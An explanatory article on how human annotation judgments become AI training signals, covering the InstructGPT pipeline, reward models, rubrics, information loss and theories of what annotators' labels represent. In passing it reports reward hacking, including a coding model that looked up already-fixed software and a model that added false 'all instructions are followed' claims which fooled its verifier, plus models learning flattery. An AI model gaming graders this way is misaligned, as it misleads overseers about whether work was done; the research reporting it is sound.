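# Information loss and design choices in the human annotation of AI training data

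## How human judgments become training data

Annotation means recording a human judgment about an item so that developers can use it to train or test an AI model. The item might be a photograph, a social media comment or a chatbot's answer. The person who judges it, called the annotator, might be a crowd worker on an online platform, a contractor with some training for the job, or a lawyer or physician hired for their expertise.

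Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Predicting text is different from answering requests well, so developers add a second phase called post-training. Much of the training signal in this phase comes from human judgments. Annotators write sample answers, choose the better of two outputs, or write criteria for grading outputs.

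The annotation pipeline starts with the task definition and ends with a signal, which is all that the training algorithm receives. Every label is meant to measure a target, such as whether a statement is true, whether a post breaks a platform's rules, or what some population prefers. A step in the pipeline can discard some of the information that an annotator's judgment contains about the target (information loss) or shift the record away from the target in a consistent direction (distortion).

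### One item's path through a pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) documented the pipeline behind InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that preceded ChatGPT. A screenshot of the annotation tool shows a request to summarize a news article and several machine-written summaries about parrots for someone to rank. An item like this passed through the following steps.

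The researchers first had to define the task. They wanted outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, but these aims sometimes conflict. They told annotators to prioritize helpfulness when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A lively summary with an invented detail could therefore be rated well under the first instructions and badly under the second, even if the annotator's opinion of it hadn't changed.

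Next, the team chose the items. Most prompts (the requests that users type) came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's test page. The team removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from any one user and filtered out personal details. The first model had no such customers, so contractors invented its prompts. Teams can also select items more deliberately to fill gaps in their data. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model for legal, tax and news work, describes steering subject experts towards topics that the existing data covered thinly.

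OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to judge the items, through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs and wrote answers to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own labels and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. They also asked for which topics or cultural groups candidates felt able to spot sensitive speech. Of the 19 annotators who later answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

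A test like this admits people partly because they already agree with the researchers. Ouyang and colleagues checked for one effect of this by hiring a second group without screening. That group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the first did. This suggests that screening did not distort the overall comparison between the models, but it provides little evidence about the sensitive cases that the screening targeted.

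The annotators worked from written instructions, which the researchers revised during the project, and could ask about hard cases in a shared chat room. For borderline cases, the rule of thumb in the evaluation guidelines was to choose the output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Since the annotators had not written the prompts and saw only the text, they had to infer what the user wanted. For example, someone who asks for a summary of an article on parrots may be a student or an editor.

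The interface then determined the form of the annotator's answer. On one screen, the annotator gave each summary an overall rating from 1 to 7 and marked yes or no for each of several faults, such as failing to follow the instruction or containing violent content. On the next screen, they ranked all the summaries from best to worst, and the tool encouraged ties between summaries of similar quality.

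The reward model received less information than the annotators provided. Software broke each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four outputs gave six pairs and a ranking of nine gave 36. The software dropped ties, so if an annotator read two summaries closely and found them equally good, that judgment was not used in training. The remaining pairs recorded only which output ranked higher, so a slight preference looked the same as a strong one.

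The last steps before training are checking the quality of the answers and combining them, and the InstructGPT pipeline did little of either. To save money, it had a single contractor judge most comparisons, so there was usually nothing to combine and no way to see where a second person would have disagreed. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five judgments per item, each with a short written reason, on a scale from -3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is). They kept the three scores closest to one another, discarded the item if even those lay more than two points apart, and rounded the average. If four annotators answered -2, 1, 2 and 2, the result would be 2, and it would not reflect the first annotator's view, whether that person was careless or was the only one to notice an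 error.

### The reward model

Training a language model takes far more judgments than people can give. In the InstructGPT project, the model produced about 256,000 answers during the last phase alone. The team therefore used the annotators' comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The team then used these numbers in place of human judgments. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

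A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the reward model's score, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 1.5 and summary B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that an annotator will choose A about 73% of the time. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. Training widens the gap slightly if the annotator chooses A and narrows it if the annotator chooses B. The adjustment is proportional to the probability the model gave to the summary the annotator did not choose, so it is nearly three times as large when the annotator chooses B (0.73) as when the annotator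 chooses A (0.27).

The pairs from one ranking are not independent evidence. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all pairs into one pool, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, memorizing its examples and predicting new ones worse. Keeping each ranking's pairs together in one training step prevented this.

The language model then answered some 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm made high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty kept the language model from moving too far from its starting point. Annotators preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters.

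Many factors affect that one number. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the interface they used. If two groups of annotators want different things, the formula still gives each output a single score.

Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same comparisons without training a separate reward model. It scores each output by how much more likely the language model has become to produce it than before this training. It then puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the model so that the chosen outputs score higher than the rejected ones.

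### Kinds of human input

Class labels sort items into categories, such as spam or not spam, and violent or not violent. Developers use them to train filters and test models. Since 2025, developers have also used them to check whether an output meets a written criterion.

Demonstrations are examples of the desired behavior, such as a summary that an annotator wrote from scratch. InstructGPT's first training stage used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model*, a 2024 newsletter article, reported that the market for demonstrations was shrinking because the best models had become more reliable than human writers on all but niche topics. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) presents a newer way to train on expert writing, in which the experts never state what makes their writing good. The method compares their writing with a model's current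 attempts, learns a rubric that separates the two, and trains the model against the rubric until the gap closes.

Labs collect preference comparisons because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Comparisons are still used where there is no single correct answer, as with a poem or a tone of voice. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that a small contract for comparisons costs around $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over about six weeks, and that the lab can expect to throw out a good part of the early batches. Ideally, annotators compare outputs from the model in training or a closely related one, since models differ in how they write. Labs have not disclosed how much of the comparison data for the newest models comes from people and how much from other AI models.

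Rubrics are lists of criteria, often weighted, against which a person or a model grades an output. Labs use them to train models on tasks that have no single right answer but have recognizable faults. Writing rubrics takes expertise. For *ARISE-RL* (2026), six specialists in travel planning and academic research followed a handbook that required every criterion to be a single assertion, checkable on its own, with an explicit condition for passing.

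People are least involved in judging outputs when tasks have automatic checks. Drawing on interviews with 18 people at AI labs and startups, Barber and Denain describe the market for training environments in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. These environments are simulated workplaces in which a model can click, search or run code. For instance, the task might be to build a table of revenue by region in a copy of a spreadsheet program. A grader, usually software, then compares the result with a reference solution. Mathematics and coding tasks came first, and office tasks are growing fast. Companies that used to sell mainly human labels, such as Surge and Turing, now sell environments too.

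Human judgment now goes into deciding what the task is and what counts as solving it, and a mistake in the grader recurs in every attempt the model makes. When it came to quality, Barber and Denain's interviewees were most worried about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. In one example, a coding model looked up a later version of the software in which human programmers had already fixed the bug. The tasks must also be of the right difficulty, because if a model always fails or always succeeds, its scores don't show which strategies work better.

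### A pipeline from 2025

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta trained a model to follow complicated instructions. Like OpenAI's pipeline, theirs starts with people and ends with reinforcement learning, but nobody in it judges which of two outputs is better.

Experts working for Surge wrote prompts, and wrote rubrics for several thousand of them. The rubric for one prompt, a request for hikes in the Ozarks, has seven criteria. For example, the answer must recommend five to eight hikes and put each trail's name in a bold, italic and underlined header. Having experts write rubrics for every training prompt would have cost too much, so the team trained a model to write them. On prompts the model had not seen, its rubrics matched the experts' with an F1 score of 0.79, where 1 would mean that it found every expert criterion and added no others. The final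 training used only machine-written rubrics.

Annotators also marked whether each model output met each criterion and gave a reason. These class labels were used to train a verifier, a model that does the same checking automatically. Its F1 score against human labels rose from 0.52 to 0.73, a large gain that still leaves a good deal of disagreement between the verifier and the annotators.

The reward was 1 if an output met every criterion and 0 otherwise. In the Ozarks example, the annotator found that the response met six criteria and failed one, because the headers were bold but neither italic nor underlined. That response would get a reward of 0, the same as one that ignored the request altogether. He et al. got worse results on their own test when they gave partial credit (53.6%) than when they used the all-or-nothing reward (58.1%). But the test counts only outputs that meet every criterion,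 so it favors the all-or-nothing reward.

Early in training, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the verifier sometimes accepted them as true. The team added two criteria, one of them against such self-praise. Similar tricks can work on a reward model, but its single score doesn't show why, while a rubric at least shows which criterion the output passed. Scoring is also cheap once the criteria exist. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run on 402 of Meta's prompts with their expert-written rubrics, for which the judging model cost about $12. The number of perfect answers on 81 held-back prompts rose from 21 to 30, but the researchers used those same prompts to pick the best of ten versions, which inflates the result.

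### Where a judgment can be lost or changed

- The task definition favors one target over another, as when helpfulness outranks truth.
- The selection of items leaves out cases that nobody then judges.
- Screening turns away people who see the items differently from the researchers.
- The instructions replace the annotator's own view, or leave a gap that the annotator fills by guessing.
- The response format has no room for a reason, a degree of preference or a tie.
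- Quality filters and averaging remove a careful minority along with the careless.
- Conversion into training data drops ties, or scores a near miss as a complete failure.
- A reward model, rubric generator or verifier imitates the human judgments imperfectly, and the model in training learns to exploit the errors.

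## What it means for a label to lose information

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes/no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. If one answer was likelier, learning the answer removes less uncertainty, so on average it is worth less than a bit. Entropy is this average for any quantity X:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x)

The sum is over the possible values of X, and p(x) is the probability of each. If half of all posts break a platform's rules, the answer to "does this post break the rules?" has an entropy of 1 bit. If only one post in ten does, the entropy is 0.47 bits, because "no" is already a good guess.

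A label can have high entropy and still be useless. An annotator who tosses a coin for every post produces labels with a full bit of entropy and no information about the posts. The quantity that matters is mutual information, the amount by which seeing the label L reduces uncertainty about the target T:

I(T; L) = H(T) − H(T | L)

H(T | L) is the average uncertainty about the target that remains after seeing the label. Suppose a judge answers yes/no questions, half of which have the correct answer "yes", and is right 75% of the time whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no". Before the judge answers, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards, the judge's answer is three times as likely to be right as wrong, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Each answer provides about 0.19 bits of information, less than a fifth of what a perfect judge would provide.

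Now add a step. Software turns the annotator's judgment J into a recorded label L, using nothing but J. Then

I(T; L) ≤ I(T; J)

No later processing of a label can add information about the target, a result known as the data-processing inequality. If an annotator hesitated for a minute between two summaries and the interface stored only the preferred one, no weighting or filtering of that record can recover the hesitation.

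*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) explains that the inequality holds only if the calculation includes any other information related to the target that the learner has. A fact-checking program with access to an encyclopedia can improve on an annotator's label because the encyclopedia is new evidence. Labels on similar items are also new evidence.

### Loss, distortion and compression

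A label loses information when it has less mutual information with the target than the annotator's judgment had. Distortion is a separate problem that mutual information does not measure. If an annotator misreads the instructions and reverses every answer, the labels are all wrong but still carry the full bit of information, because anyone who knew of the mistake could undo it. The training procedure does not undo it, so the reward model learns the opposite of the target.

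Collecting more labels reduces random error but not distortion. If many independent judges are each right 75% of the time, the majority is almost always right. But if 60% of annotators overlook the same well-written falsehood, adding more annotators only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

Compression discards detail on purpose, which is harmless if the detail is irrelevant to the target. In that case, I(T; L) = I(T; J). When OpenAI's software split a ranking of four different outputs into six pairs, it preserved their order, because the ranking can be rebuilt from the pairs. Dropping ties, however, lost the information that an annotator had ranked two outputs equally. Whether a detail is irrelevant depends on the target. For example, an annotator's nationality is irrelevant to whether 17 × 23 is 391 but may be highly relevant to whether a joke is offensive.

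Suppose five annotators compare two answers, and the number who prefer answer A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5. The count has an entropy of log2(6), or 2.58 bits. The majority label is A for counts of 3, 4 and 5 and B for the others, so its entropy is 1 bit. A pipeline that keeps only the majority label discards 1.58 bits of information about the count.

If the target is what these five people think, all 1.58 bits count as loss. The loss is smaller if the target is support for A in a large population from which the five were randomly drawn. This calculation assumes that every level of support from 0% to 100% was equally likely beforehand, which also makes the six counts equally likely. The count then carries about 0.86 bits of information about the population's support for A and the majority label about 0.51, so the loss is about 0.35 bits. The rest of what the pipeline discarded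 reflects chance in who was sampled, since five other people from the same population might have voted differently.

### How many bits judgments supply

The response format limits how much information a label can carry. A choice between two outputs can carry at most 1 bit, a rating from 1 to 7 at most 2.8 bits, and a ranking of four outputs without ties at most 4.6 bits. Actual judgments, such as those of the judge who is right 75% of the time, carry less, partly because annotators' attention is limited.

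Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, adds attention to the Bradley-Terry formula. Xing multiplies the difference between the two scores by an attention factor β and adds a term η for habits such as picking the first answer shown. The result is the log-odds of choosing A, meaning the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of choosing A and choosing B:

log-odds of choosing A = η + β × (value of A − value of B)

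The values here are those the annotator would assign after careful thought. A 50-50 split may mean that the two answers are about equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that hardly anyone notices, so that β is close to zero. A lab cannot tell these cases apart from the choices alone, however many it collects. When attention is low, the information in each label falls with the square of β, so halving attention means a lab needs about four times as many labels for the same confidence.

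Uneven attention can also distort a ranking. Suppose A is the best answer, B the second best and C the worst. Annotators choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but B over C 88% of the time, because C's flaw is obvious only next to B. The majority chooses the better answer in every pair, yet a Bradley-Terry model fitted to an equal number of comparisons for each pair gives B the highest score, because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

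Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers. Giving each of 32 models a single score lost 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after correcting for sampling noise. This loss is tiny, but the analysis excluded ties, which were 31% of all votes. It also pooled many prompts and voters, which can itself create inconsistencies, so the result does not show that attention was the cause.

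*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) models human feedback as a channel with limited capacity and reaches a related theoretical conclusion. If that capacity is fixed, more data alone cannot push the error below a certain bound. Once training has extracted the useful signal, further optimization can fit quirks of the channel, which may be how models learn to flatter.

Most recent estimates of how many bits a training signal carries concern reinforcement learning with automatic graders, where people supply the tasks and the grading criteria. The blog essay *bits per sample* compares two ways of teaching a model that gives the right answer with probability p. Showing the model the right answer supplies −log2(p) bits. Marking its attempt as right or wrong supplies at most the entropy of a yes/no outcome with probability p. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, showing it the answer supplies about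 6.6 bits, while marking its attempt supplies at most about 0.08.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* uses the data-processing inequality to bound how much information about the grader a model can gain from each attempt under policy-gradient methods, the standard reinforcement learning algorithms for language models. The grader affects the model's update only through a single number, which measures how the attempt scored relative to other attempts. The update therefore cannot contain more information about the grader than that number does, which is roughly 1 bit per attempt for pass/fail grading. In one of the lab's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so the whole run supplied at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes.

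*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that ordinary next-word training offers about 3 bits of information per token (a word or piece of a word) for most of the process. A pass/fail grade after 10,000 tokens of reasoning offers at most 1 bit for all of them. Partial credit would raise that maximum. Meta's hiking request had seven criteria, so marking each one yes or no could provide up to 7 bits, while the all-or-nothing reward could provide only 1.

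*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that calls itself speculative, suggests that reinforcement learning works despite these figures because the few bits it provides concern exactly the task at hand, while most of the bits in ordinary text concern something else. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They allowed training to adjust only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, in a model with about 7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%. Training on worked solutions, which contain far more text but don't mark which parts matter, reached only 83% with the same 13 numbers.

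Unlike a demonstration, a reward teaches a model little if the model rarely produces the right answer. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, hid random two-digit codes in the answers of some training examples. A model trained on the answers retained 92% of the information in the codes. A model that only received rewards for correct guesses retained none, because it almost never guessed a code. On tasks where the model often produced the right answer anyway, such as adding three-digit numbers, training with rewards left it with about 57 bits of information from 2,000 individual examples, compared with 193 bits for training on the answers.

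The same weakness affects preference comparisons. If both outputs are poor, choosing the better one does not record what a good one would contain.

### Phan's argument for keeping disagreement and reasons

In *The Judgment Paradox* (2026), Ivan Phan, an independent researcher, argues that pipelines discard the most valuable part of expert judgment. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

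1. Pipelines reduce several experts' judgments to one consensus label, which discards the spread of opinion.
2. They also discard the experts' reasons, even where the experts agree.
3. Models need both the spread and the reasons to learn when certainty is warranted.
4. Pipelines should therefore keep both.

Phan blames this loss for part of models' overconfidence and flattery, and adds that annotation has received little investment. As a remedy, Phan proposes a data format called the Rich Annotation Object. By default, five experts judge each item without seeing one another's answers. Each expert records a verdict, a confidence level, the main consideration behind the verdict (such as safety or factual accuracy), a short justification and notes on what a better response would contain. Each expert then reviews the other four judgments anonymously, marking separately whether they agree with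 the reasoning and with the verdict. They can answer "cannot evaluate" to either question. The finished record includes all of this, plus the vote split, a classification of the disagreement and a score for how contested the item is.

In Phan's example, five psychiatrists compare two replies to a user who is thinking about suicide. Three prefer the reply that puts immediate safety procedures first, and two prefer the one that builds rapport. One of the three thinks a colleague's reasoning for the second reply is sound and would apply to a patient at lower risk, but thinks the danger here outweighs it. A majority label would record only that the first reply won.

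Phan does not expect a better reward model to be enough, because reinforcement learning would still push the language model towards the answer the majority prefers. For contested items, Phan recommends training on written demonstrations, such as a response explaining both clinical approaches and when each applies. Phan says the pipeline is untested and proposes a pilot study.

### How well the premises hold

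The premise about consensus labels assumes that several people judged each item, which was rarely so in the InstructGPT project.

Single labels can still show how annotators are divided if many items are alike. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a blunt answer to a certain kind of medical question, and a pipeline collects 1,000 such comparisons, each from one randomly chosen annotator. About 600 will favor the blunt answer. The Bradley-Terry model fits these data best when it predicts a 60% chance of that choice, so the reward model can learn the split. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the additional information about each item comes from the other 999 labels.

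Majority labels make disagreement harder to recover. If 60% of annotators prefer the blunt answer, five annotators vote on each comparison, and the pipeline keeps only the winner, the blunt answer wins about 68% of the time. With 80% support, it would win 94% of the time. A model trained on the winners would learn that people agree more than they do. Phan's premise is therefore strongest for majority labels and for unusual items with few others like them, which may well include a reply to a suicidal patient.

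Some of the variation in labels is noise. Phan puts agreement among experts on preference tasks at roughly 63% and acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the remaining 37% reflects coherent differences in approach. We can't work this out from the agreement rate, because two judges who answer independently and are each right 75% of the time will agree on 62.5% of balanced yes/no questions, even if every question has one correct answer. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical model that divides the variation into parts due to the item, the annotator and the circumstances in which the label was given. Estimating these parts requires the individual judgments, so the presence of noise is a reason to store them.

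The premise about reasons is harder to assess. Suppose two annotators prefer the same answer to a question about combining medicines, one because the dosage is correct and the other because it includes a warning to consult a pharmacist. If the goal is only to learn which of these two answers is better, their identical labels may be enough. But suppose that in the next comparison one answer has the correct dosage and the other has the warning. The two annotators would probably disagree, which could be predicted from their reasons but not from their earlier labels.

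Phan calls agreement for different reasons robust because two lines of thought lead to the same conclusion. That is sometimes true, but two pharmacists who independently notice the same fatal dose in the answer they rejected deserve more trust than two people with different but weak reasons. Different reasons don't guarantee independent judgments either, because both annotators may have liked the longer answer and justified it in different ways afterwards.

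*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* gives a small mathematical example of a correction that conveys more information than its label. A teacher has one of two targets in mind and corrects one of two spots in an image. The correct label is the same at both spots, so it doesn't reveal the target. But this teacher always marks one spot for the first target and the other spot for the second, so the choice of spot provides one bit of information. Inferring the target from the spot is justified only if one knows this habit. Written reasons have the same limitation. An annotator who mentions dosage may have cared most about dosage, or may have found it the easiest thing to write down.

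Phan expects some annotators to write boilerplate reasons or have a chatbot write them, and relies on the peer reviews to expose both. If a chatbot sees only the item and the annotator's verdict, then by the data-processing inequality its justification cannot contain any information about the annotator's thinking beyond the verdict, however expert it sounds.

The spread of votes is useful for judging how certain an answer is. If three independent judges are each right 75% of the time, a unanimous answer is right about 96% of the time and a 2-1 answer only 75%. A majority label hides this difference. But models can learn how certain to be without several votes per item. A weather forecaster can learn what a 70% chance of rain means from days on which it either rained or didn't, and a language model learns which words might come next from texts that each continue in only one way. However, such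 single outcomes don't provide the reason for the uncertainty, which a model would need to explain the psychiatrists' disagreement to a user.

The conclusion also depends on cost. With five experts, Phan's procedure requires five justified judgments and 20 written peer reviews for every item. Even if each review took no longer than an ordinary comparison, the same effort would produce about 25 single judgments on 25 different items. If the target varies little between experts, a model would probably learn more from the 25 items. Phan accepts that each annotation would cost more, and hopes to recover the cost by using the records to test models as well as train them. Storing the individual votes and comments that a pipeline already collects is far cheaper. NVIDIA's team, for example, already had several scores and written reasons for each item.

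## What a label is meant to measure

The mutual information I(T; L) between a target T and a label L can't be calculated until someone defines T. Developers often leave T undefined by asking annotators whether an output is "harmful" or "helpful" without saying whether to apply the company's standard, give their own opinion or estimate what the public thinks.

*Don't Take it Personally* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) analyzes about 20 ratings for each of 10,000 short texts. In one joke, the narrator claims to "help blind kids" and then explains that "blind" was a verb. When asked how offensive the joke was in general, women gave it an average of 2.2 out of 5 and men gave it 0.17. The researchers chose this example for its large gap. Across all the jokes, women gave higher offense ratings only slightly more often than men did.

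Suppose a chatbot tells a joke about injuring a child, and two of five annotators say it is offensive. A pipeline that keeps only the majority answer records "not offensive". If the label is meant to measure the share of the public that finds the joke offensive, this record has lost information. If the label is meant to show whether the joke breaks a company policy against jokes about injuring children, the record is wrong, and storing all five votes would not correct it.

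### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles that annotators can play.

In the extension model, annotators label the cases that the designers have no time to decide themselves. They should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any answer they disagree with.

In the evidence model, annotators know something the designers don't, so a designer who disagrees with them has a reason to reconsider. The annotators' answers may be evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or about a community's views, such as what people in a country find offensive. A physician's training makes their answer good evidence about the dose. Evidence about a community's views can come from people who know the community well or from a representative sample of its members.

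In the authority model, the annotators' answers count because of who the annotators are. Coyne calls them a "mini-legislature", whose decision gives the designers a reason to act even if they think the decision is mistaken. For the annotators to have this authority, Coyne argues, they must be a random or representative selection of the population, and the designers must have agreed, at least implicitly, to accept their decisions.

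Each role calls for a different pipeline:

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | "Which output best fits company policy?" | Compare them with the designers' own labels, or with one another | One winning answer is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Compare them with one another | One winning answer is usually enough |
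| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Use neither the designers' labels nor agreement | Keep the share who gave each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative group | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Use neither the designers' labels nor agreement | Use whatever rule is fair, with majority rule as the usual default |

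Agreement is a useful check when all annotators are trying to apply the same standard. But when the team wants to measure a range of opinion, removing people who disagree removes part of that range. Coyne says less about how to check answers in that case. One option is to ask the same person again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Position* because they found an annotator who had rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions.

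The roles of evidence and authority can support each other. A jury's verdict, for example, has force both because jurors are good at finding the truth and because the court picked them at random. Authority and extension cannot be combined, because choosing annotators for their agreement with the designers removes the independence that gives them authority. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, unless the designers themselves want to follow an outside standard, such as avoiding whatever the public finds offensive.

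### Five answers to one joke

If the five annotators are meant to judge as the designers would, they should be asked whether the joke breaks the company's rules. If the designers look at the joke and decide that it does, the right label is "offensive" and the three annotators who said no made errors, which may be a sign that the guidelines are unclear. If the designers never see the joke, the majority answer is a reasonable guess at what they would have said.

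If the target is public opinion, none of the five made an error by giving their honest view. Their answers suggest that 40% of people find the joke offensive, but with only five answers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The team should store the share, collect more answers, and look at who answered. If the two who said yes were the only women, giving women and men equal weight would raise the estimate to 50%.

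Coyne does not think offensiveness is a matter of objective fact, but whether the joke makes light of injuring children is close to one. Suppose the team uses the five answers as evidence on the second question, and two of the three people who said no had missed the pun. The team should discard those two answers, leaving two to one for yes. In a poll of the public, the same two answers would count, because the public includes people who miss puns.

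If the five are a random panel whose decisions the company has agreed to accept, a three-to-two vote under majority rule allows the chatbot to tell the joke, even if the designers find it tasteless. If the rule fixed in advance were instead that two objections block a joke, the same votes would ban it. A real panel would have to be larger, because five people are too few to represent a population.

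The panel would also need to be asked a different question, because people tolerate much of what offends them. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) had about 20 Americans judge each of 2,310 YouTube comments on political news. In the general sample, Democrats and Republicans each wanted to ban only 23% of the comments their own group had marked as offensive, and independents wanted to ban 17%. A developer who treated "offensive" as a vote for removal would remove far more comments than the annotators wanted removed.

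### Objections to the authority model

Coyne answers three objections. One is that "authority" is too grand a word for annotators clicking through chatbot answers. He replies that he means only the standing to give others reasons that are somewhat binding and don't depend on the giver being better informed. He adds that a person can have this standing without issuing commands.

Another objection is that annotators judge outputs against a value such as harmlessness, so they can only provide evidence about whether an output is harmful. Coyne replies that many cases are so open-ended that annotators are deciding whether the output is harmful more than reporting it. If annotators are asked only which output they prefer, there may be nothing for their answers to be evidence about.

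The most serious objection is that the designers choose the annotators, the questions and the rule for combining answers, so the annotators have no independent authority. Coyne compares them to agencies that governments create and then let operate independently. This supports the idea that authority can be delegated, but a law usually protects an agency's independence, while a company can ignore a panel it set up. How much authority annotators have therefore depends on whether the company follows their answers when it dislikes them.

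### Mixed roles in published pipelines

Coyne classifies several well-known pipelines by how their designers described and justified them. He places InstructGPT under extension, because the OpenAI researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and selected annotators who agreed with them. He places Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant under evidence, because Anthropic let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. DeepMind's work of the same year also fits the evidence model, since annotators reported whether outputs broke specific rules, such as a ban on financial advice.

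Coyne's examples of authority include jury learning, a 2022 method that models each annotator separately and lets a developer decide which groups determine the result, and in what proportions. The example seems to fit only loosely, because a developer who picks the jury can also change it, and a hand-picked jury does not meet Coyne's condition of random or representative selection.

One of the three kinds of failure Coyne found is self-defeat, in which parts of a pipeline work against each other. For example, Anthropic relied on the crowd workers' own judgment but also discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel, which mixed in the designers' views. Coyne also criticizes OpenAI for asking candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could identify, since this looks like a search for independent evidence. That example is weaker, because OpenAI's designers may just have wanted their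 model to avoid what those groups find offensive, which Coyne's own exception would allow.

Fragmentation happens when instructions don't say whose standard applies. The InstructGPT annotators had to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One annotator might have applied company policy, another their own values, and a third their idea of public opinion. The reward model would then learn from a mixture of answers to different questions. Coyne suggests this partly explains why annotators so often disagree.

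Misattribution occurs when a company's public account of its pipeline doesn't match how the pipeline works. For example, a company might remove every annotator who disagreed with its staff, then say that representatives of the public decided how its chatbot behaves. This would seem to shift responsibility for harm to the annotators, even though the company had kept control. Outsiders can rarely check such accounts. Lambert points out that commercial RLHF is closed, so nobody outside can tell whether a trained model reflects the instructions that annotators received.

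### One pipeline for each question

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and giving each its own pipeline. There is no right answer for a chatbot's tone, and the product belongs to the company, so annotators should extend the designers' judgment. For a medication dose, annotators should be experts who provide evidence. To find out whether song lyrics with offensive words are acceptable, a company should sample the community's views.

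Coyne also considers whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a fact, and no panel should vote on it. But whether a chatbot should take a stance on a politically charged question affects everyone, and Coyne would leave that decision to a representative group. A company might still prefer to extend its own judgment, which has the advantage of making clear who is responsible for the result.

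Separate pipelines cost more, and someone must still decide how much weight to give each dimension when they conflict. Coyne replies that a single overall score already relies on such weights but hides them. That is true, but it doesn't settle what the weights should be. He proposes asking whether the weights, too, should come from the designers, from evidence or from representatives.

Splitting a judgment into factual questions can also change the answer. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented simple rules for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each rule banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Some participants saw the rule and said whether an item broke it. Others never saw the rule and said only whether each feature was present. For this second group, the researchers counted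 an item as a violation if it had any of the three features.

Asking about features produced more violations in all four settings, although the two methods should give the same result. The share of participants whose answers implied a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. Telling participants what the judgment was for did not remove the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging a violation, because a wrong accusation could hurt someone. Coyne proposes separating different values, such as accuracy and tone, rather than breaking a single rule into its conditions, so this result does not count directly against his proposal. But rubrics do break one judgment into many small ones, so they may have the same problem.

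### Applying a guideline or giving an opinion

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish prescriptive from descriptive annotation. Prescriptive annotation asks annotators to apply a written guideline whether or not they agree with it, while descriptive annotation asks for their own view. A social media company that wants to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher who wants to know what people consider hateful needs descriptive ones.

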